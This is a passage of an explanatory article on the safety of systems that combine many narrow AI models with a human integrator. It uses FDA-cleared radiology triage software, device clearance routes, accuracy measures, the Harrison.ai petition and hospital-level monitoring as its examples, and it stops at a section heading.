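# Safety of Systems Built from Many Narrow AI Models and a Human Integrator

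## What is a composite system of narrow models with a human integrator?

A composite system is a set of AI models, each with one bounded task, whose outputs inform a single decision. Often a person, called the human integrator, combines those outputs and makes the decision. The most developed examples come from radiology. The design also interests people who work on AI safety because it might provide much of the benefit of advanced AI without any single system that plans and acts by itself.

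A patient arrives at an emergency department with severe abdominal pain, and the staff take a CT scan, a stack of X-ray cross-sections, of the abdomen and pelvis. The images go to the hospital's archive for a radiologist to read, and a copy goes to a group of programs. One checks for appendicitis, another for a blocked small bowel, and another for a tear in the wall of the aorta. If any program detects a suspicious pattern, it notifies the radiologist, who opens that scan sooner. The radiologist then reads all the images, weighs any notifications against the images and the emergency doctor's notes, and writes the report that the surgeons will act on.

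Hospitals can buy software much like this. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a product from the Israeli company Aidoc that flags eleven conditions on body CT scans, including appendicitis, kidney stones and a fractured pelvis. This type of clearance, called a 510(k), allows a company to sell a device that is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Aidoc offers the product together with software for three conditions cleared earlier (aortic dissection, large aortic aneurysm and free gas in the abdomen), for a total of fourteen.

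The FDA (2026) permits the eleven-condition product to act only as triage software, which brings urgent scans forward and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. The product sends a flag for each suspected condition, with a low-quality preview image captioned "Not for diagnostic use, for prioritization only". It does not mark the original images or move any scan down the reading queue. Clinicians who receive a notification still have to view the full images. In Aidoc's test, the product brought urgent scans forward an average of 45 seconds after the process started.

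### The terms

A narrow model, or specialist, is a model permitted to do one bounded task and give a fixed kind of output, whatever its internal architecture. It can be built from a foundation model, which is a large model with broad training. Aidoc made its eleven-condition product by fine-tuning a foundation model, or training it further for particular tasks. It did the same for its older program for aortic dissection, which the FDA (2025) cleared separately. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reports that DeepHealth's chest X-ray software is also built on a foundation model, and its only output is marks showing where on the image an abnormality may be. These products are all narrow because a radiologist cannot use them for other tasks, such as getting a second opinion on a treatment plan.

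A model in such a system is narrow because of what it is permitted to do and the interface it is given. A regulator can write down both and test whether the system complies. Narrowness in this sense doesn't describe what the underlying model could do with a different interface.

The Aidoc product also shows that counting models can be difficult. Calcalist's *FDA clears Aidoc's foundation-model AI for broad clinical triage* contrasts it with separate, single-purpose tools, and it is one software module. But it gives a separate flag for each condition, and Aidoc tested each condition separately, on 280 scans each. For questions of safety, it seems best to treat each separately tested flag as the output of a separate narrow model, though eleven of them have a common origin and may be wrong together.

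A general agent is one AI system that plans and acts across many kinds of task with little step-by-step direction. This definition combines generality and agency, and a system can have one without the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A chatbot that only answers questions, but on any subject, fits this definition and has little agency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as an AI that makes plans to achieve goals, adapts over many steps and interacts with its environment, with little or no human oversight. A warehouse robot might fit this description even if it is useful only in a warehouse.

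Generality comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to a split between "narrow" and "general" and proposed five levels, the highest being a system that can do every human cognitive task in every domain. The appendicitis program ranks near the bottom of any such scale, and a product that flags eleven conditions ranks slightly higher. Nobody has a principled way to say how many conditions a program must cover before it stops being narrow.

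A composite system consists of several narrow models that serve one decision. If a hospital runs an appendicitis program in its emergency department and a mammography program in its breast clinic, the two narrow models do not form a composite system, because no one has to combine their outputs to make a decision. The Singapore Consensus uses a wider term, "AI system", for one or more models joined to other components such as a user interface.

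The human integrator must actually receive the models' outputs, combine them and decide. A radiologist who signs whatever the flags suggest holds the position without doing the work. Automation bias, the tendency to accept machine output without enough checking, can lead even a conscientious person to do nearly the same.

### Three arrangements

Narrow models can be combined in parallel, as a cross-check, or in a chain, and the integrator has a different job in each case.

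In a parallel arrangement, the models answer different questions about the same case. In the emergency CT, for example, the appendicitis and kidney-stone flags can each be right or wrong without contradicting the other. The radiologist connects the findings. If one model flags diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the wall of the colon) and another flags free gas in the abdomen, the two findings together suggest that the colon has perforated, which is a surgical emergency. No program on Aidoc's list outputs "perforated colon". The radiologist must also check for conditions that the list leaves out. An inflamed gallbladder is a common cause of abdominal pain but is not among the fourteen conditions, so a very sick patient's scan can still raise no flags.

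A cross-check uses more than one model to answer the same question. Suppose the hospital buys a second appendicitis program from another company and runs both on every scan. The outputs can conflict, but the radiologist can look at the appendix and decide between them. The radiologist also needs judgement when the programs agree, because they can make a common-cause error, a mistake that several models make together because they share data, design or input. This can happen if both programs learned from the same scans or both fail on the same blurred image. The second "yes" then adds much less evidence than it seems to.

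In a chain, one model's output is another model's input. One program might outline the spleen on every slice, and another might grade the injury inside the outline. If the outline cuts off the lower end of the organ, where the tear is, the grading program returns "no injury", which is correct for the data it received. A radiologist who sees only the grade cannot catch this error. To integrate a chain properly, a person also needs to see the intermediate outputs.

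Something similar can happen even when the earlier step involves no AI. According to the FDA, Aidoc's software receives only scans whose metadata (the labels stored with the images) match preset criteria. A mislabeled scan would presumably never reach the algorithm, and the radiologist would get no notification, just as when the algorithm examines a healthy patient's scan. The lack of a notification is therefore weaker evidence that a patient is healthy than it seems, unless the hospital's system also shows which scans the software has processed.

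Real installations may combine these arrangements. For example, a hospital might use a chain as one branch of a parallel set and add a cross-check for the condition it most fears missing.

All three differ from software, usually called an ensemble, that runs several models on one question and merges their scores by a rule its makers fixed in advance. If one appendicitis model returns 0.9 and another 0.2, the average is 0.55, even if a surgeon removed the patient's appendix ten years ago. A radiologist with the patient's record would discard both scores. The FDA's clearance relies on this kind of knowledge, since the agency expects doctors to use the flags "in conjunction with other patient information". An ensemble can still be part of a composite system. Because it gives one answer to one question, the radiologist can use it like any other narrow model.

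Having an AI direct the specialist models is a larger departure. For example, a program might read the emergency doctor's note, choose which detectors to run, order a further scan when two results conflict and draft the report. The detectors are as narrow as before, but the software now does the planning and combining that the radiologist used to do. The system as a whole comes close to the Singapore Consensus's definition of an agent, which includes delegating tasks to other agents. The person who approves the draft gets a finished conclusion instead of the separate findings. Eric Drexler's proposal that many bounded AI services could together supply very broad capability depends a good deal on whether a person or an AI directs them.

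### How to measure a narrow model

Four measures recur wherever people discuss the accuracy of such models, and Aidoc's test for appendicitis provides the numbers. Three senior radiologists first settled which of the 280 scans showed appendicitis. Aidoc then ran its software on the scans and compared the flags with their verdict. The percentages that the FDA published work out to these counts:

| | Appendicitis | No appendicitis | Total |
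|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 138 | 3 | 141 |
| No flag | 3 | 136 | 139 |
| Total | 141 | 139 | 280 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 138 of 141 (97.9%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged, here 136 of 139 (97.8%). Both figures are somewhat uncertain because there were so few scans. The 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity runs from 93.9% to 99.6%.

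Prevalence is the share of all patients tested who have the condition. Here it is 141 of 280, about half, because Aidoc assembled the set to contain plenty of scans both with and without the condition. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, and it matters most to a radiologist who has just received a notification. In the table it is 138 of 141, the same as the sensitivity, but only because there are as many misses as false alarms.

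Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Suppose 5% of the patients a hospital scans have appendicitis. Of 1,000 patients, 50 have it, and the program flags about 49 of them. It also flags about 20 of the 950 who do not, so the positive predictive value falls to roughly 70%. For the same program at a prevalence of 1%, it is about 31%, which means more than two in three flags are false alarms. This calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same on the hospital's own patients, which they may not.

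Sensitivity and specificity also trade off against each other. The program gives each scan a score and flags the scan if the score is above a threshold. Aidoc tested several thresholds. At the most sensitive threshold, the appendicitis program missed 1 case and raised 16 false alarms on the same 280 scans. At the most specific, it missed 5 cases and raised no false alarms. Someone has to choose the threshold, and the right choice depends on how bad a late diagnosis is compared with interrupting a radiologist.

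### How many such devices exist

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled devices authorized for sale in the United States, which it updated on 4 September 2026 (FDA, *CDRH New*, 2026). In *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 devices on the list that month. Radiology accounts for 1,230 (76%), and cardiovascular medicine is second with 154. According to Mesko, no device on the list uses generative AI or a large language model. This is consistent with the listing of Aidoc's product, because a foundation model can have a flag as its only output.

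Radiology's share of new authorisations fell from a peak of 85.5% in 2020–2022 to 77.5% in 2023–2025, according to Lee and Youn (2026) in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. The number of authorisations kept growing throughout, to 331 in 2025 by their count.

These totals are an uncertain guide to how much narrow AI doctors use. The list is not exhaustive, as MedTech Dive notes, and the FDA sometimes adds older devices to it. It includes hardware with built-in AI as well as standalone software. The FDA regulates only some of the AI in health care as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), so the list leaves out much administrative software, for example. The totals can also overcount, because a new version of an old product is counted again if it needed a new authorisation.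 Lee and Youn also point out that "authorization is not adoption", and the totals don't measure sales.

AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* describes a study of the 1,430 devices authorised up to the end of 2025, which found that 502 of 740 companies had only one device on the FDA's list. A hospital that wants wide coverage may therefore have to combine devices from several suppliers, or buy from one of the few with a large range. Each entry on the list corresponds to one company's submission, so the set of programs a hospital runs on its emergency CT scans has no entry of its own.

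## How is a single specialist model cleared as a medical device?

On 6 May 2025 the FDA received Aidoc's application to sell a retrained version of its program for aortic dissection, a tear in the inner wall of the body's largest artery. The FDA cleared the program on 30 May. Aidoc used the 510(k) process, the route by which most AI devices enter the US market, and the documents that the FDA (2025) published on the program let us follow one model through it.

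### From intended use to clearance

A company first defines the device's intended use, meaning the task, patients and users for which it wants to sell the device. Aidoc's program looks for dissection on CT scans of the chest, abdomen or both, in patients aged 18 or over injected with contrast dye. Its users are hospital networks and "appropriately trained medical specialists", and it may only flag scans for earlier attention. The intended use determines which rules apply and what the company has to prove. This clearance provides no evidence of how well the program works on children or on scans without contrast.

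The company then chooses a predicate, a device already legally on the market, and argues that its own device is substantially equivalent. In broad terms, the two must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety question or make the new device less safe or effective. Aidoc's predicate was the previous version of the same program. Its comparison table lists the same users, body parts and type of notification for both. The main differences were in how Aidoc trained the algorithm and how well it performed. But the table's entry for both algorithms is "Artificial intelligence algorithm with database of images", so an outsider cannot tell what Aidoc changed.

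US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Triage software is in the middle one, class II, so it must meet special controls, which are requirements the FDA writes for one type of device. The rule for triage software (*Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers*, Federal Register, 2020) requires the company to describe the algorithm in detail, including its inputs, its outputs and its effect on clinical practice. Under the same rule, the software runs in parallel with ordinary care, which "remains the default option for all cases". If Aidoc's program misses a dissection, a radiologist should still read the scan in its usual turn.

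Aidoc tested the program on 509 existing scans from five US sites. The scans came from different times or different centers than those used for training. Three senior radiologists determined that 205 of the scans showed a dissection. Aidoc had decided that the program would pass if the whole 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity and specificity both lay above 80%. The program missed 15 dissections and raised 22 false alarms, which gave a sensitivity of 92.7% (interval 88.2% to 95.8%) and a specificity of 92.8% (89.2% to 95.4%).

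This result doesn't show that the new version is at least as accurate as the old one. Aidoc's public summary compares their speed (the new version takes an average of 10.7 seconds to send a notification, down from 38.0), but it gives no accuracy figures for the old version, though the FDA may have seen some.

As in the appendicitis example, the positive predictive value is much lower when the condition is rare. Dissections made up 40% of the test set, and about 90% of the program's flags there were correct. Aidoc's published positive predictive value is 24.7%, which means about three in four notifications are false alarms. The company didn't state the prevalence it assumed, but the other numbers imply about 2.5%, which is presumably closer to what a hospital would see. That many false alarms may well be acceptable for an emergency in which delay can be fatal.

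The labelling has to match the intended use, so the program carries the same warning against diagnostic use as Aidoc's eleven-condition product.

Clearance also comes with duties after sale. Aidoc must register with the FDA, list the device, report adverse events and run a quality system, which includes procedures for controlling design changes and correcting faults. The FDA's letter also cites a rule against "misbranding by reference to premarket notification", which stops companies from presenting a 510(k) clearance as official approval of the product. The letter does not explicitly require Aidoc to measure the program's accuracy in the hospitals that buy it.

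### When there is no predicate

If no existing device is similar enough to compare with a new one, the company can file a De Novo request, provided the risk is low or moderate. The FDA then assesses the device on its own evidence and, if satisfied, creates a new device type with its own special controls. Makers of later devices of that type can use the first as a predicate and follow what the FDA calls the "less burdensome 510(k) process", according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues final order reclassifying radiological CAD software*. Premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices (class III), is the most demanding route because the company has to show that the device itself is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials.

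Radiology software has moved toward the easier routes. Software that helps to diagnose breast lesions needed premarket approval until July 2017, when the FDA began to put it in class II, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II*. Software that marks suspicious areas on images followed in January 2020. A review of 1,016 AI devices by Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues, *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, found that 96.5% came through the 510(k) route, 3% through De Novo and under 1% through premarket approval.

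Some critics fault the 510(k) route for relying on equivalence to a predicate instead of direct trial evidence, and they cite an analysis in which up to a third of the predicates did not use AI. The criticism is fair about trials, but the FDA also considers other evidence, such as Aidoc's test on 509 scans. How much a 510(k) clearance is worth as evidence depends a good deal on which tests the FDA requires for that type of device.

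### Four types of radiology software

The FDA divides the radiology software discussed here by its output. The usual abbreviations begin with CAD, for computer-aided detection or diagnosis.

| Type | Output | Main thing to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (CADe) | Marks where an abnormality may be | Doctors find more with the marks, without too many false alarms |
| Diagnosis (CADx) | A score for a finding that the doctor has picked out | Doctors judge findings better with the score |
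| Combined (CADe/x) | Marks and a diagnostic assessment | Doctors both find and judge better |
| Triage (CADt) | A notification that a scan may be urgent | The flags are accurate and arrive early enough to help |

DeepHealth's chest X-ray program is detection software. According to Hall (2026), in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*, it finds lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other abnormalities and marks where they are. A doctor looks at these marks while deciding what the image shows, so a wrong or missing mark can directly change the reading. A triage flag is supposed to affect only how soon the doctor reads the image.

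That difference explains why the FDA asks for different tests. A standalone test runs the software by itself on scans with known answers, as Aidoc's did. A reader study compares how a group of doctors read the same scans with and without the software. The usual design is the multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, which uses many doctors and many scans so that one unusually skilled doctor or a few easy cases cannot decide the result. When the FDA proposed in 2018 to move detection software to class II, it named reader studies as a way to show that doctors perform better with the software, AuntMinnie reported.

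The two kinds of test can give different results. Suppose a set of X-rays contains 100 cancers. A doctor working alone finds 80 of them, and a detection program also marks 80. If these are the same 80, the program adds nothing. If the program marks 15 of the 20 that the doctor misses, the doctor could find up to 95 with its help, but only by accepting all 15 of those marks and still reporting every cancer they found that the program didn't mark. The program's standalone sensitivity is 80% in both cases.

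Reader studies are slow and expensive, and doctors may not behave in them as they do at work, because they know they are in a study, the set contains an unusual number of cancers, and no patient is waiting. A triage flag probably changes more than the timing of a reading, since a radiologist who opens a scan because of a dissection alert already has a diagnosis in mind. Aidoc's standalone test cannot show whether that makes the reading better or worse.

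### Harrison.ai's petition

Harrison.ai, an Australian company that makes radiology software, asked the FDA in October 2025 to drop the 510(k) requirement for many of these products. According to the American College of Radiology's comments to the agency (2026), a company that already held one clearance for detection or diagnosis software could have sold more software of those types without a new 510(k). For triage software, it would have needed an earlier triage clearance.

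The existing special controls would still have applied, along with some new ones. The company would have had to write a plan for monitoring each product after sale and make the AI's results exportable. It could have supplied the device only to sites that trained their staff to use it, and the main users would have needed to be able to interpret the images without it.

Harrison.ai argues in *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a blog post about the petition, that US patients are missing out on software that is already routine elsewhere. It says AI assists with only about 1% of diagnostic radiology tasks in the United States, and that the country may be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033. The company describes a system that checks for more than 100 findings at once, much as a radiologist does, but its nine US clearances cover 13 findings.

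The gap between 100 and 13 probably does leave some patients without useful help, but it doesn't show that the FDA asks for too much evidence. A program that is good at finding a collapsed lung may be poor at finding an early tumor, so someone has to check each one. The FDA can also handle several findings in one submission, as it did with Aidoc's eleven-condition product.

The FDA refused the petition on 1 April 2026, arguing that the exemption would be against the public interest and that the law did not allow it (Al-Faruque, 2026, *This Week at FDA*). In its 16-page letter, which Carey describes in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the FDA mainly argued that a past clearance is poor evidence about a future product. A company that holds one may not be proficient in the methods behind the cleared device, and those methods may not suit the next device. Each new condition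 calls for its own clinical expertise, representative set of scans and way of establishing the right answer. The FDA also objected that companies would write their own monitoring plans and the agency would have no mechanism to evaluate them.

According to the letter, every 510(k) that the FDA cleared under one CAD product code over several years had been put on hold at some point. The reasons always included problems with test methods or results, and many of the companies already had a clearance for CAD software. The FDA took this as evidence that experienced companies still make mistakes that review catches. Harrison.ai argued that it shows the requirements are badly designed, since even companies with a good record cannot meet them at the first attempt.

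The number fits either reading, and choosing between them requires knowing what happened during the holds. If companies found real weaknesses and fixed their software, or withdrew claims that their data did not support, the FDA is right. If they mostly reran analyses and ended up with the same product, Harrison.ai has a point. Harrison.ai wants the FDA to track how often companies remove findings or narrow the intended use during review, which would help settle the question.

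The petition also claimed that radiologists "readily" detect changes that affect a device's safety, by looking at the images or through routine testing. If that were true, the doctor would be a reliable safety check and review before sale would matter less. The FDA replied that doctors often have to decide without knowing the true answer for a particular patient. In breast screening, for example, a radiologist may be unable to tell a correct mark from a false alarm without a biopsy. The software's error can therefore lead to a wrong diagnosis before anyone can discover it.

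The FDA's answer seems right, and the case for it is even stronger when changes are gradual. Suppose the sensitivity of Aidoc's program fell from 93% to 80% at a hospital with a new scanner. At a prevalence of 2.5%, 1,000 scans would include 25 dissections, and the program would miss about five of them instead of two. A radiologist might notice each miss when reading the scan, but to notice the trend, somebody would have to record the misses found by all the radiologists over months and compare them with an earlier period. That is much harder than spotting a ridiculous output, such as a mark outside the patient's body, which radiologists can often do.

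Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the petition, according to Carey. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) accepted that the petition identified legitimate problems but called the exemption inadequate and potentially harmful. Members of the American College of Radiology worried that hospitals would have to take over checking whether devices are safe, without payment. The FDA published another Federal Register document on the exemption on 16 September 2026, according to its list of device news.

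Harrison.ai now supports a narrower change, in which standalone tests would replace reader studies as the main evidence. It argues that clinicians routinely verify the AI's output. The American College of Radiology made a similar suggestion for exempted devices, provided that the users are qualified to read the images alone. But someone who reads images well alone may read them less well with a program's opinion on the screen. Reader studies measure how well clinicians read with the program, so dropping these studies would mean assuming that qualified readers do this well. That assumption is in doubt, and experiments on automation bias test it directly.

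Some newer products do not fit any of the four types. In November 2026 Harrison.ai announced that its software for drafting radiology reports had received a breakthrough designation from the FDA (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA and priority in review, but not permission to sell. A draft report combines findings into a conclusion, which is the radiologist's job in a composite system, and it is unclear what the right test for such software would be. In August the FDA (2026) asked for views on how to assess medical devices that use generative AI, both before and after sale.

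### Updating a cleared model

In refusing the petition, the FDA suggested that companies use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) instead. A PCCP lets a company agree on changes with the FDA in advance and then make them without a new application each time. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and how they might affect safety. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, say that the August 2025 guidance covers all three routes to market and explains when a change still needs a new submission.

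Aidoc's dissection program could use such a plan. Its public summary mentions none, and Aidoc submitted the retrained algorithm as a new 510(k). With a plan, Aidoc might have agreed with the FDA beforehand that it could retrain the algorithm on scans from new scanners and release the result if sensitivity and specificity stayed clearly above 80%. It would need fresh test scans from time to time, because a company that keeps testing new versions on the same 509 scans will gradually select versions that happen to do well on those scans.

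The FDA wants the plans to be specific. *PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that Jessica Paulsen, an official at the agency's digital health center, advised companies to include only changes that would otherwise need a new submission, and to give reviewers enough detail to be confident in them. An earlier version of the guidance, from December 2024, had added a section on version control, according to *Final FDA guidance on PCCP includes clarification on version control* (Al-Faruque, 2024). Version control also matters to the human integrator. A radiologist who has learned over a year that a program tends to mistake a certain blur for a dissection may keep allowing for that error after a new version has stopped making it.

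Harrison.ai welcomes these plans but says that, as the FDA currently runs them, they do not solve its problem. This seems correct, because a plan has to keep the device within its intended use. It therefore works well for a company that wants to improve a dissection program but badly for one that wants to add 80 new diseases. But the FDA's argument for a separate review is strongest when a company adds a new disease.

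### The evidence behind cleared devices

Loganathan and colleagues found that fewer than one in five of the devices they reviewed had support from a cited prospective study, in which researchers plan the test first and then collect results as patients arrive. Most relied on existing data or on comparison with a predicate. Descriptions of the technology also lacked detail. About 56% mentioned machine learning, deep learning or a specific type of neural network, 29% used only basic AI terms, and 16% gave no detail about AI.

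These figures cover what companies disclosed, and the companies may have done more. The review also gives no exact count of the prospective studies. Public summaries are still outsiders' main source of information, as the American College of Radiology points out, and some are carelessly written. Aidoc concludes its summary for the dissection program by stating that the software looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, presumably because the text was left over from another submission.

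Better disclosure would not by itself show that patients benefit. For the dissection program to save a life, the flag has to be correct, the radiologist has to open the scan sooner because of it, the surgeons have to operate sooner, and the time gained has to affect whether the patient survives. Aidoc measured the flag's accuracy and how quickly it arrived. The remaining steps are plausible because dissection is an emergency, but they depend on the hospital. If a radiologist already reads emergency scans within minutes, an early flag saves very little time.

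Reports of harm don't fill this gap either. Harrison.ai argued in its petition that few adverse events had involved the types of device it wanted to exempt. The FDA answered that performance failures such as false positives can put patients at risk but are not recorded as adverse events (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*). The agency added that its own review may partly explain the low number of events and recalls. If the software and the radiologist both missed a dissection and someone later discovered it, the miss would probably be recorded as a diagnostic error and might never lead to a report about the software. A device with no recalls may therefore be accurate, or it may have made errors that nobody has traced to it.

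The best remedy is probably to measure each program's performance where doctors use it. The American College of Radiology runs a registry, Assess-AI, that compares results at individual sites with national benchmarks, and the College wanted the FDA to make participation a condition of any exemption. But it also says that most radiology practices, especially small ones, lack the resources to verify a device's performance themselves and receive no dedicated payment for doing so.

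## Who checks the combination, and who answers for it?

Checking several programs that work together is harder than checking one. How much of that checking someone else has already done depends on who combined the programs. A company may build several functions into one product, or apply to sell software for several findings at once, as Aidoc did with its eleven conditions. A hospital may also buy products from different makers and run them on the same scans.

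In the United States, companies have to consider how the functions of one product affect each other. When one application covers several findings, they test each finding separately. The FDA doesn't review the set of products that a hospital assembles, and no one appears to have published a test of such a set as a whole.

### Several functions in one product

The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) defines a function as a distinct purpose of a product, so software that stores, transfers and analyses data has three functions. The function under review is the one the company wants the FDA to clear or approve. An "other function" is anything else in the product that the FDA does not review before sale. It may fall outside the legal definition of a medical device, belong to an exempt type, or be something for which the FDA has chosen not to enforce its rules.

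The company asks whether each "other function" affects the safety or effectiveness of the function under review and, if so, whether it could add risk or make performance worse. Typical warning signs are that one function supplies data for the other's calculations, or that the two share a processor or a screen. If harm is possible, the company should describe the effect in its application, analyse the hazards and test the reviewed function with the effect present. If the "other function" can only help, the company may leave it out of the application, unless it wants to mention the benefit in the labelling. It has to document its assessment in every case, and FDA inspectors can ask to see it.

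One of the FDA's examples is a product that diagnoses brain injury from electrical signals and the patient's answers to a computer questionnaire. The FDA reviews the diagnostic function but not the questionnaire, which it classes as an "other function". Because the diagnostic algorithm uses the answers, the company still has to show that it has limited wrong entries and that the algorithm can detect them. The product is a chain, like the spleen programs described earlier, and the FDA is right to check for errors that pass from one part to the next.

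The FDA acknowledges, however, that a cleared device may include functions it has not assessed. The policy also covers only functions within a single product. If two companies' programs send notifications to the same screen, neither program is an "other function" of the other, even though the radiologist has to divide attention between them.

The policy's closest example to a hospital's combination involves biopsies. A company sells software that tracks a needle on ultrasound and wants it to work with various needle guide kits. The FDA doesn't evaluate the kits, but it expects the company to test the software with them, for instance by showing that the needle lands within half a millimeter of the target. The company has to do this because it claims that the products are compatible. A company that sells an appendicitis flag makes no claim about how well the flag works alongside other companies'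 flags, so it doesn't have to do this kind of testing.

### Several findings in one application

The predicate for Aidoc's eleven-condition product (FDA number K252970) was Aidoc's program that looks only for aortic dissection. Aidoc argued that the two were substantially equivalent because both send the same type of notification and use modules fine-tuned from a locked foundation model, meaning one that does not keep learning in use. It added that each of the eleven conditions is urgent. The FDA agreed that the products were substantially equivalent. The comparison table shows the difference in the number of conditions, but Aidoc did not treat it as a new safety question.

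The main requirement was an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.95 for each condition. The AUC is the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen scan with the condition than to a randomly chosen scan without it. The program met this requirement for all eleven conditions. Sensitivity ranged from 94.0% for kidney stones to 99.3% for spleen injuries, and specificity from 95.7% for abscesses to 99.3% for kidney injuries and large bowel obstruction.

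The summary gives only one result for all eleven conditions together, the average time to notification. It doesn't give the share of patients with none of the conditions who would still get at least one flag, or the share of patients with at least one condition who would get no flag. A radiologist needs both numbers to know how much weight to give a flag or the lack of one.

Aidoc may not have had the data to calculate joint figures. Eleven tests of 280 scans each would need 3,080 scans without overlap, but Aidoc used 1,769, so many scans were used in more than one test. Even so, the radiologists who set the right answers may not have checked every scan for all eleven conditions. The thresholds are another obstacle. Aidoc tested five for each condition, and if a hospital can set each condition's threshold separately, which the summary leaves open, there are about 49 million possible configurations.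 Aidoc could still have published joint figures for the default configuration.

The case for testing each condition separately depends a good deal on the rule that unflagged scans keep their place in the queue. Under that rule, if the software misses a condition, the patient should be no worse off than without the software, whether it checks for one condition or eleven.

Moving a scan up the queue delays every scan it passes. Suppose a radiologist takes ten minutes per scan, and programs flag two scans at the back of the queue. If the radiologist reads those two first, everyone who was ahead of them waits twenty minutes longer, even though every company can truthfully say that its program moved no scan down the list. The delay grows with each product the hospital adds, so a test of one condition at a time cannot measure it. The delay is worth accepting only if enough of the flags are correct.

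In November 2025, the FDA cleared a second product, from the Boston company a2z Radiology AI, to flag seven conditions on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, according to the clearance documents that Innolitics reproduces (K252366). The documents state that the findings "are intended to be used together as one device".

| | Aidoc (K252970) | a2z (K252366) |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 11 | 7 |
| Predicate | Aidoc's program for aortic dissection | Another company's program for bleeding on head CT |
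| Test scans | 280 per condition, with some overlap | The same 675 for every condition |
| Sensitivity, by condition | 94.0% to 99.3% | 88.9% to 98.0% |
| Specificity, by condition | 95.7% to 99.3% | 88.6% to 98.1% |
| Accuracy for all conditions together | Not given | Not given |
| Average turnaround | 45 seconds | 58 seconds |

The accuracy figures don't allow a fair comparison of the two products, because the companies used different scans and mostly different conditions. The difference in test design matters more. Because a2z used the same scans for every condition, it knew the right answer for all seven on each scan. It could have counted how many scans the program flagged despite their showing none of the conditions, but it published results for one condition at a time. It did report that the program stayed accurate on scans that showed more than one condition, which partly tests how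 the findings affect each other.

An application can also cover only some of the conditions that a company's products flag. In March 2026 the FDA cleared another Aidoc product for four conditions on CT scans of the chest and abdomen, including a collapsed lung and fluid around the heart. Aidoc again used the dissection program as its predicate and tested detection of each condition on 280 scans. A hospital with both products can get fifteen kinds of flag from Aidoc, but neither public summary covers how the two products perform together.

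### Products that a hospital joins

Aidoc's list leaves out an inflamed gallbladder, which a2z's includes, so a hospital might run both products on its emergency scans. It would then have two programs for diverticulitis and two for small bowel obstruction, and each pair could give conflicting results. The FDA has reviewed both products, but neither clearance covers a patient whom only one of them flags.

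Platforms make such combinations easier to set up. *New Imaging Platform Allows Single-Integration Access to Multiple AI Vendors* (Hall, 2025) describes one from Harrison.ai that connects a hospital to several companies' programs through a single installation. Some of these platforms have their own regulatory certification and others do not, according to Hardian Health's *When does a radiology AI marketplace need regulatory certification?* Certifying the platform is useful because a platform that loses a notification can do as much harm as a program that never sends one. But delivering every output correctly does not show that the outputs help a radiologist when they arrive together.

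The combination can also change after the hospital sets it up. The FDA approved a change control plan together with a2z's product, so a2z can retrain the program, or alter parts of its neural network, without a new application. Each new version must pass the same accuracy tests, and a2z has a procedure for telling users what has changed. If a hospital runs products from six companies, each company may release new versions at different times, so the combination the hospital tested in January may have changed by June.

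This leaves only the hospital in a position to test the whole combination. *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024), from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, gives hospitals minimum standards for the period between a product's regulatory approval and its routine use, when they should establish whether, and how well, it works for its intended purpose. The College's *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* recommends what hospitals should monitor afterwards, with help from medical physicists, clinical engineers and IT staff.

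More concretely, the Royal College of Radiologists proposed in a draft of the monitoring guide that hospitals look for patterns in the errors, such as a type of disease that the AI keeps missing, and use them in staff training. It also said that companies should report how long their software takes and how often it fails. Hospitals should track what happens to patients after the scan, such as whether follow-up scans increase. They should also report harmful incidents to the UK regulator themselves rather than rely on the company to do it.

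Tracking follow-up scans is probably the most useful of these for a composite system, because it measures the combined effect of all the programs. If the hospital adds a sixth program and follow-up scans rise by a tenth with no more disease found, the combination has got worse, even if every program is as accurate as its maker promised. The incident reports also matter because the hospital sees all the products together. The FDA's policy requires a company to report a death even when it cannot tell which function of its product contributed to it, but each company answers only for its own product.

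A hospital could also test the combination directly by running every program on 1,000 recent scans, recording all the flags for each patient and comparing them with the final reports. That would give a good estimate of how often healthy patients get flags, but it would be a poor test of misses. A condition that affects 1% of the patients would appear in only about ten scans, and the final reports may also omit some cases. Hospitals could pool their results to get enough cases, but only if they ran the same versions of the same products with the same thresholds.

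The incentives don't favor this kind of work. Interviewees in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, a study of cancer care, pointed out that institutions must notify the medicines regulator before they evaluate an AI program on new patients, but not when they buy one and start using it. Evaluating a program therefore means more paperwork. In a trade magazine feature on AI tools in radiology, Hardner (2026) notes that an FDA clearance doesn't account for drift, the gradual change in a program's performance as patients and equipment change. Hospitals have to monitor drift themselves.

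### European duties

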